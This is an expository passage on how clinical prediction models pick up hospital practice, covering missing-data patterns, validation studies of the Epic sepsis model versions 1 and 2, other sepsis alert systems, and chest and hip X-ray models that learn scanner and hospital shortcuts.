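Imputing the missing lactate values would not have solved the hospital's problem. Of the tested patients, 40% had high lactate. If the missing values were filled in with the same proportions, a model trained on the tested patients would give the 800 untested patients an average risk of 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%, but only 2% of them die.

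### Two different risks for one patient

Catoire and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about missing data comes from failing to say which risk a model should estimate. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the values that are present and *M* for the pattern of gaps. The two candidates are

P(*Y* | *X*) and P(*Y* | *X*, *M*).

Their example is a patient with a head injury who may be taking blood thinners. An unconscious patient cannot tell the doctors about medicines, so a blank medication field raises the estimated probability of a serious brain injury. P(*Y* | *X*, *M*) uses this clue, which P(*Y* | *X*) leaves out.

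As long as staff keep ordering tests in the same way, the risk that includes *M* is more accurate, and with enough data developers can learn it whatever the reason for the gaps. The risk without *M* would stay correct after a missingness shift, but it is harder to estimate. In the lactate example, this risk is 32 in 120, or 27%, for patients with a high result and 24 in 880, or 2.7%, for those with a normal one. A model with those two numbers would have predicted the right total after the change, but nobody could have worked them out from the old records, in which 800 patients had no result.

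Catoire and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data with five different causes of missing values. Methods that used the pattern of gaps came close to the best possible accuracy in all five. Multiple imputation without indicators came close to the best possible estimate of P(*Y* | *X*) in three of the five. They did not simulate a shift.

Their test on real patients is less convincing. They predicted severe injury in 678 people who arrived at a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents, and scored each method by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). Forecasting 21.7% for everyone, the share of patients who had severe injuries, would have scored about 0.170. Separate models for each pattern of missing data did only slightly better, at 0.165, and multiple imputation did much worse, at 0.228. Imputation did just as badly on the 424 patients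 with nothing missing, so something other than the missing data must have gone wrong.

### Does it help to ignore the gaps?

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, doubted that a model would work better when moved between hospitals if it ignored staff habits. "Clinical presence" is their term for the pattern of when staff look at a patient and what they measure. They used data on 31,692 intensive care patients from an earlier version of the Boston MIMIC database and made use of differences between weekends and weekdays. Patients who went on to do well had fewer tests if they came in at a weekend.

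The team compared seven ways of predicting survival from the first day's laboratory tests. They trained each model once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on the same weekend group. They measured how much the two versions differed in ranking score, a relative of AUROC. The difference was 0.016 for a neural network that ignored the timing and the gaps, and 0.011 for one that received them as features. It was also 0.011 for the team's own design, which takes the same features but must predict when the next tests will come and which ones staff will order, as well as how long the patient will live. At 30 days, the team's design had a smaller difference than both of the others, 0.013 against about 0.02.

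So ignoring the gaps did not help. The evidence that using them helps is weaker, because each of these differences has a standard deviation of around 0.01. Evaluating a model on a weekend in the same hospital is also less demanding than evaluating it in a new hospital or after a blood test becomes universal.

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, found more mixed results in 48,336 intensive care records. When the model used data from a patient's whole stay, missingness indicators improved the AUROC by between 1.2% and 7.7%, most of all for predicting a long stay. They helped with sepsis even at a hospital that had supplied no training data. But a useful sepsis model has to give warnings during the stay. When the model made hourly forecasts from the data available so far, the version with indicators caught cases earlier but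 raised more false alarms, and its AUROC was 0.9% lower than without them. Data from a whole stay include tests that doctors ordered after they had recognised the illness, which may account for some of the improvement in the whole-stay results.

Singh and colleagues also point to a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the organisers withheld one hospital's data from the entrants. Scores were substantially lower on that hospital's data, and they dropped more for models that made elaborate use of missing values than for models that used simple indicators of missingness or none.

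### Must the reason for a gap be known first?

Those who treat patterns of missing data as a signal can argue that they are often the only trace of tacit context in the structured record. Agniel and colleagues write that a test ordered at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and physical examination of the patient, little of which anyone codes. Nurses leave similar traces when they chart vital signs more often for patients who worry them. A model that ignores these patterns still isn't neutral, because staff chose which results would exist.

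The signal can be useful even when it is wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine one model that reads a lung scan and another that follows what the doctor did after seeing it. If the scan model predicts high risk but the doctor's actions imply low risk, either the model or the doctor has made a mistake, and somebody should look at the scan again.

El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the empty cell*, argue by contrast that gaps in medical data are essentially never random, that the causes are often social, and that analysts must ask how the data came about before they model anything. They cite an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, staff checked blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients, and 8% more often in English speakers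 than in people who spoke other languages. A model that has learned to treat frequent checks as a sign of danger would therefore rate a patient who speaks another language as slightly safer than an equally ill English speaker.

No indicator can flag a patient who is missing from the data entirely. Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice, and people who leave this way have a death rate almost 50% higher over the following eight years. Unequal access to care keeps others from reaching a hospital at all. Even within a clinic, *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* found that staff who felt uncomfortable asking about patients' social circumstances recorded them unevenly.

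The blood sugar figures also show how hard this demand is to meet. The differences are small, and the lower end of each confidence interval is only 1% above no difference. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the language gap may arise because night staff let a patient sleep when waking them would mean finding an interpreter, or because English speakers may be better able to speak up. The counts are consistent with both explanations. It is similarly unclear why oxygen readings were missing for trauma patients in Bordeaux. They were missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the rest, although Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the reading when someone looks stable.

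The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Agniel and colleagues also warn that records are unsuitable for many research questions unless analysts consider how the records were produced. A hospital that only wants to plan its beds can use the pattern of orders without knowing the reasons for it, as long as someone notices when the pattern changes. To decide which patients need a doctor's attention, the hospital also has to know why tests were or weren't ordered. A patient with sepsis whose doctors ordered no early blood count has the same gap in the record as a patient who didn't need one, and a model that has learned to associate such gaps with lower risk will lower both patients' risk scores. Monitoring how often staff order each test would detect a sudden switch to routine lactate testing, but not neglect that has continued at a steady rate for years.

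## The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic sepsis model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Epic, which makes the model, also sells the software in which many hospitals keep their records. The model's inputs included doctors' own treatment decisions. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 and found that most of its apparent accuracy came from scores computed after doctors had recognised the illness. Version 2 is much better, but more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 in August 2025.

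At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die during their hospital stay, according to the CIDRAP news report *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Once staff suspect sepsis, they can quickly start the main treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. But sepsis is hard to recognize because fever and a fast pulse are also common in other illnesses. Karandeep Singh, a physician who worked on the Michigan studies, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is happening.

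Hours matter in treating sepsis because organs can keep failing while the infection is untreated. CIDRAP repeats a claim that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, but gives no source for it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, say more cautiously that timely treatment is associated with lower mortality. Hospital records alone don't reliably show how much harm an hour's delay does, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, as they did with the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data.

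### How version 1 worked

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is the familiar weighted sum with one change to the training. The program looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × total size of the weights.

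The second term penalizes large weights, so a feature keeps a large weight only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. This helps keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The software computed a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert, and Epic suggested a value from 5 to 8.

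The model's sepsis labels came from hospital bills. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, so a billing code is an unreliable sign of who had sepsis. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh explained to the University of Michigan that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, it probably would not have appeared on the bill, and the patient would have counted in training as not having sepsis.

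The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture, then orders antibiotics at 2:30. At 2:45 the model processes the antibiotic order, and the patient's score passes the threshold for an alert. At 3:30 laboratory results come back and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal criteria would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had ordered the blood culture 45 minutes before the alert.

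### The first Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic health system in 2018 and 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the patient met the US CDC's surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

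The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709, or 67%, of the patients with sepsis. It correctly flagged 843, a PPV of 12%. Of those 843 patients, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped only the other 183, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and argued that the threshold was low and suited to a rapid response team willing to check many patients. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real time. It told TechTarget, a trade publication, that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

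Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and the threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range and was the one Michigan used for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more septic patients. Epic's argument about the 183 patients is stronger, since catching a few neglected patients could justify many unnecessary checks, though old records cannot show whether an alert would have changed their care. Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

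Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for version 1 from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in one earlier study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and best at two where fewer than 5% did. A hospital with many very ill patients needs warnings more, but its patients without sepsis also have abnormal pulses and blood tests, which makes the septic patients harder to identify.

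### Scores from before anyone acted

The 2021 study tested scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors often act sooner, because they need not wait for every criterion before ordering antibiotics and US quality measures reward hospitals for treating sepsis early. Kamran and colleagues therefore asked how well version 1 ranked patients before the record contained any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

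The study covered 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre between October 2018 and December 2020, including 3,766 (4.9%) with sepsis. Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, at least one of these came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, the median blood culture 46 minutes and the median lactate test 43 minutes.

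For each stay, the researchers took the highest score the model had produced up to a given cut-off time, since the highest score determines whether an alert goes off. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

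The first row's results look excellent, but they are useless to a doctor because they include scores from days when the patient was already known to have sepsis. In the last row, the AUROC is no better than guessing, and the PPV is about equal to the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who would develop it.

Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop partly to label leakage, which is especially likely when a model's inputs include treatments. Such a model's alerts can be correct, since patients on antibiotics for suspected sepsis are more likely to have it, but the alerts go to clinicians who already suspect sepsis.

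The AUROC depended on which sign of suspicion was the cut-off. It was 0.61, almost unchanged, when the cut-off was the order for fluids, but 0.53 when it was the blood culture, which doctors may order only when their suspicion is strong. It was 0.49 when the cut-off was the first diagnostic order (culture or lactate) and 0.55 when it was the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). Diagnostic orders tend to come before treatment orders, which also makes the task harder.

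### Was there simply less to go on?

An earlier cut-off leaves a model with less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Even a model that ignored antibiotics could therefore do worse at the earlier cut-off, and the researchers checked for this in two ways.

First they divided the septic patients into five groups by the number of orders recorded by the first sign of suspicion. In every group, the model did worse before that point than before the criteria were met. But the gap was smaller in groups with more orders, which suggests that a shortage of data explained part of it.

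They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Before the sepsis criteria were met, it was nearly as good as Epic's, with an AUROC of 0.60. Before the first sign of suspicion, its AUROC fell to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and that of the comparison model by 0.09, so by a rough estimate three-fifths of the fall would have occurred even in a model that didn't use orders.

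The scoring method may explain some of the fall in AUROC that the two models share. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, and the first order usually came earlier, so the model had produced only a few scores for them by then. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who never had any of the four orders could reach a high score at any time in their stay. This difference would lower the AUROC of any model and might take it below 0.5.

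The study is strong evidence that version 1 did not help at this hospital before doctors acted, but weaker evidence about how much of that failure came from the antibiotic inputs. Removing those inputs would have stopped the model from basing its predictions on the doctor's own decision to prescribe antibiotics, but the comparison model's results suggest that this alone would not have produced a useful early warning.

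### What Epic changed

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, some months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. A hospital can also adjust the model to its own past patients before switching it on.

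In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list antibiotics among the likely reasons for version 1's poor results and write that version 2 addressed the earlier concerns about method. This implies that version 2 no longer uses antibiotic inputs, though they do not state this.

The team followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems from the day each system introduced version 2. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters, or 3.3%. The researchers tested scores from before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then repeated the test using an earlier cut-off, before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the septic patients.

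| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median warning before first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2, shown in the second row, corrects much of the failure that Kamran and colleagues found. Moving the cut-off back to the first order lowers its accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, so little of that accuracy comes from scores computed after doctors acted. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order.

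The new 0.80 at Michigan is not directly comparable with the old 0.47. The 2026 study included emergency visits that ended within hours, and at Emory and MetroHealth the median visit lasted about five hours. Such visits can include patients with minor problems, such as a sprained wrist, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Version 1 offers a fairer comparison because it kept running silently on the same patients. Before the sepsis criteria were met, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold, both before the criteria were met and before the first order.

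A hospital still cannot assume that these figures will hold for its own patients. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The model performed worse at Michigan and Oregon, where cases are more complex and sepsis more often develops after admission, than at the two systems that include community or safety-net hospitals.

### Patients the figures leave out

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a count. These patients made up 9.8% of all septic patients at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

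Excluding these patients is reasonable if the aim is to test the scores the model is meant to give. A hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the model will catch should count them as missed. The model flagged 60% of the remaining septic patients, so its sensitivity among all septic patients was about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that no one needed an alert. Even so, the model's coverage depends on how fast a hospital draws blood and runs the test, which has nothing to do with the patient.

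The label leaves out other patients entirely. Sepsis-3 defines the illness as organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and a computer has to turn this into fields in the record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if two things were true:

- someone took a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order; and
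- the patient's score for organ failure rose by at least two points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

The first condition describes what the staff did. A patient with sepsis who never had a culture, or who died before anyone gave antibiotics, is counted as not having sepsis. If the model flags this patient, the evaluation records a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that its analysis left out untreated sepsis.

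Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the staff recognise and treat 90 of them. One model flags 60 of those 90 and none of the other ten. A second flags 55 of the 90 and all ten whom the staff missed. The second model detects more cases, 65 against 60, including the patients who most need an alert. Measured against a label that counts only treated patients as having sepsis, however, its sensitivity is 61%, compared with 67% for the first model, and its flags on the ten missed patients count as false alarms. A buyer comparing the usual figures would therefore choose the first model.

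Removing antibiotics from the inputs does not solve this, because antibiotics are still in the label. Staff at all four sites could also see version 2's alerts, and when an alert prompts them to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found no noticeable change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

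The first order also does not show when suspicion began. A nurse may worry for an hour before a doctor orders anything, and a doctor may order lactate as routine. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of stays, and 38% of lactate orders came from a ready-made set of orders instead of an individual request. A warning three hours before the first order may therefore come much less than three hours before staff at the bedside suspect sepsis.

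### The cost of an alert

At 60% sensitivity, 74% to 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis. The Michigan figures imply that version 2 flagged about 19% of encounters there, about the same share as version 1 flagged in the 2018 and 2019 stays. However, version 2 flagged more of the septic patients.

These figures count each patient once, but a nurse sees alerts one at a time and wants to know whether this patient is about to become septic. Wong and colleagues also evaluated every score separately. To find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts. For sepsis within four hours, the range was 24 to 69. For sepsis at any later point in the stay, it was 4 to 8, which may be tolerable if the response is something like adding the patient to a watch list.

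A test in Boston found a wider gap between the two ways of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,951 stays at the three Tufts hospitals. Version 2 was running there without showing its scores to staff, so no alert could have influenced the care or the label. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients.

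The model's AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient. The researchers also tested, for each hour of the stay starting two hours after admission, whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC for these hourly predictions was 0.62. At the threshold of 25 that Epic had suggested for a first evaluation, PPV fell from 14.5% per patient to about 4% for the hourly predictions, or from about 6 false alerts for each true one to about 24.

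Counting by patient makes a model look better for several reasons. For patients with sepsis, the evaluation used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For the others, it used the whole stay, but their median stay was under five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues point out that choosing which score to count requires knowing when sepsis will begin, and clinicians don't know that while treating the patient.

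The hourly figure of 0.62 probably understates how well version 2 performs in general. The four systems in the other study had adjusted the model first, and their AUROC for individual scores with a 12-hour horizon was 0.75 to 0.85. The Tufts method also ranked patients only against others at the same hour of their stay. This removes time since arrival as an easy clue to sepsis, since 72% of cases there began within 12 hours of arrival.

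Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At Tufts, the same mute lowered the average AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later became septic often had a false alert early on, and the mute that followed could suppress a later alert that would have come at the right time.

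The number of alerts can also change even if the model stays the same. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that version 1's alerts rose sharply as the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and organ failure, which are also typical of sepsis. A threshold that produced a manageable number of alerts in January could therefore produce too many for staff to handle by April.

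### Do the alerts save lives?

Other sepsis models have better reported results than Epic's, including lower death rates. One is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which came from Johns Hopkins University and is now sold by the company Bayesian Health. CIDRAP reports that a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals found that septic patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts.

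This comparison cannot show that the alerts saved anyone, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on. They may respond sooner when sepsis is obvious, or when the ward is quiet enough for everyone to get better care. Patients whose alerts went unanswered may have had other serious illnesses that hid the sepsis and also made death more likely. Researchers can adjust for what the record contains, but it often doesn't include a clinician's reason for ignoring an alert.

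The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in April 2026. CIDRAP quotes the company as calling it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion. The FDA's summary (2026) describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, with a better label than the usual one. A computer set aside the patients with no signs of infection and related organ failure, and physicians reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began. Reviewers can recognise a case that the treating staff missed, provided the chart contains enough evidence of it.

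The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic patients, or 79.4%. The company had aimed to show that the true figure was above 80%, but missed this target because the lower end of the confidence interval was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance. Of 1,895 separate flags, 11.7% were correct. A flag counted as correct if it fell within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, including time after onset. The device's inputs also include medications and orders for specialist consultations. The results therefore don't show how often the device recognizes sepsis before the doctor does, a test that version 1 of Epic's model failed.

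The clearance rested on similarity to an earlier product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which hospitals use only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Because that suspicion is a stated condition of use, users don't have to ask whether the score merely repeats it.

COMPOSER, a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego, uses about 150 variables to monitor emergency patients. HealthITAnalytics reported that deaths from sepsis fell by 17% after its introduction. Other changes over the same period, such as new staff or a milder season of infections, can look like an effect of the model. The alerts can also change which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. If 10 of every 100 septic patients used to die, and alerts lead doctors to diagnose and treat 20 more people with mild illness who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls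 from 10% to 8.3%, a 17% reduction, even though no lives are saved. Nothing suggests that this happened in San Diego, but the death rate among diagnosed patients is not enough to rule it out.

Wong and colleagues cite a test of Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system developed at Duke University, at several sites and note that the system's overall accuracy is generally higher than version 2's. Ranking patients well is a reason to expect some benefit, but a test of ranking does not measure whether patients lived longer.

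The evidence that Epic's own model helps patients is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. However, MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that later took part in the 2026 validation, reported a benefit from a randomised study in its emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the alert received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute such a difference to the alert system rather than to the kind of patient or the diligence of the staff.

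The MetroHealth study took place at one hospital, where alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and other prescribers, so the benefit can be attributed only to the alerts and the staff response together. Its outcome, days alive and out of hospital, combines survival with length of stay, so a gain could come mostly from earlier discharge. The study appeared in early 2022, before Epic released version 2, so the alerts must have come from the version that performed so badly at Michigan. An alert that gives a doctor no new information might still speed up treatment if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug. Version 2 ranks patients far better, but the 2026 study did not measure its effect on deaths, and Wong and colleagues call for research that does.

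## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A developer who is worried about antibiotic orders in a sepsis model can delete them from the inputs. The developer of an X-ray model can't do this with traces of how the hospital works, because they are in the same pixels as the lungs.

Suppose Mrs Doyle had a chest X-ray on the night she arrived. She was too breathless to walk to the radiology department, so a technician brought a portable machine to her bed and placed a small metal letter in the corner of the picture to mark her left or right side. A researcher may later receive little more than the image and a label such as "no pneumonia", which software extracted from the radiologist's report. The file leaves out why her doctor wanted the picture, where the technician took it and what treatment she had already had. But a model can pick up clues to some of this from the image. The style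 of the letter differs between hospitals, her posture suggests that she was in bed, and a tube in her chest would mean that doctors had already treated her.

### How a shortcut arises

Most of the models described here are convolutional neural networks. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, later layers combine these into shapes, and the last layer uses the shapes to estimate a risk. Developers don't choose the patterns, and a pattern in the corner of the image is as useful in training as one in the lungs if it predicts the label equally well.

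In an invented example, hospital A admits very ill patients, and 36% of its chest X-rays come from people with pneumonia. Hospital B sees mostly outpatients, and 4% of its chest X-rays come from people with pneumonia. Each hospital contributes 1,000 films (X-ray images) to the training data, and the two hospitals use different metal letters. At every hospital, a hazy patch is visible in the lungs on 70% of films with pneumonia and 30% of films without it. The table compares three models. "Error" is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the label.

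| What the model uses | Training error | AUROC, A and B together | AUROC at hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | 0.143 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Metal letter only | 0.134 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.117 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The letter predicts pneumonia better than the appearance of the lungs does, because 360 of the 400 pneumonia cases come from hospital A. Using both gives the lowest error, so training moves the model towards using both. The resulting model gives a film from hospital A a 57% risk of pneumonia if it shows a hazy patch and 19% if it doesn't. For hospital B the risks are 9% and 2%, so a clear film from hospital A gets a higher score than a hazy film from hospital B.

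At hospital C, 10% of films come from people with pneumonia. Half of its films have letters like hospital A's and half have letters like hospital B's, for reasons unrelated to illness. The model's AUROC falls to 0.60, which is worse than if it had never learned to use the letters. If hospital C flags every film with a predicted risk above 15%, it will flag all 500 films with letters like A's and none of the others. It will catch half of its pneumonia cases, as it would by flagging 500 films at random.

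The developers could discover this by testing the model on each hospital separately. Every film from hospital A has the same letter, so the model can distinguish patients only by their lungs, and its AUROC drops to 0.70. The same happens at hospital B. Testing on new films from both hospitals together would not reveal the problem, because the model would again score about 0.83.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

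Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained versions of a neural network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on X-rays that weren't used to train it.

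| Training films | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined films, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's films alone. Much of the difference came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and scored every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film had an AUROC of 0.861.

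A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it in 30,436 of 30,450 films from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal letters were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average. Differences in the machines, image processing or file compression could leave such traces.

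To check that unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
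| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the training films from each hospital, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on films from the training hospitals, but all four unequal training sets led to lower scores in Indiana than the equal set did. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The lowest score, 0.641, has a confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

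The first table also shows that in Indiana, the network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.815, higher than either network trained on films from one. People who cite the study tend to overlook this result. The estimates are too uncertain to show that pooling the films helped, but they don't suggest that it did harm. The 0.931 was a misleading forecast of how the network would do elsewhere.

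Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may have come from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films from their reports counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. A network that recognised Mount Sinai was therefore partly predicting how the software labelled films there.

The problem remains even when a model is used only at the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

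### Hip fractures and the scanner

Some of the same researchers then measured how much a network could learn about a hospital's routines from an X-ray. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, the network identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. It predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as it detected a fracture (0.78).

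The team also built a model that used no images, only facts about the hospital's process that were known when the technician took the X-ray, such as the scanner and the order's priority. It predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its predictions. Doctors and triage staff had already judged who was likely to have a broken hip, and their judgment determined how urgently each patient was X-rayed and on which machine.

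The researchers matched the test patients to find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or these circumstances. They selected films without a fracture from patients similar to those with one, so that the matched characteristics could no longer predict which films showed a fracture. Against randomly selected films, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex barely changed it (0.76), and matching on weight, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on the hospital's process, it fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Matching only on age and sex, the details that public image collections most often include, would not have revealed the problem.

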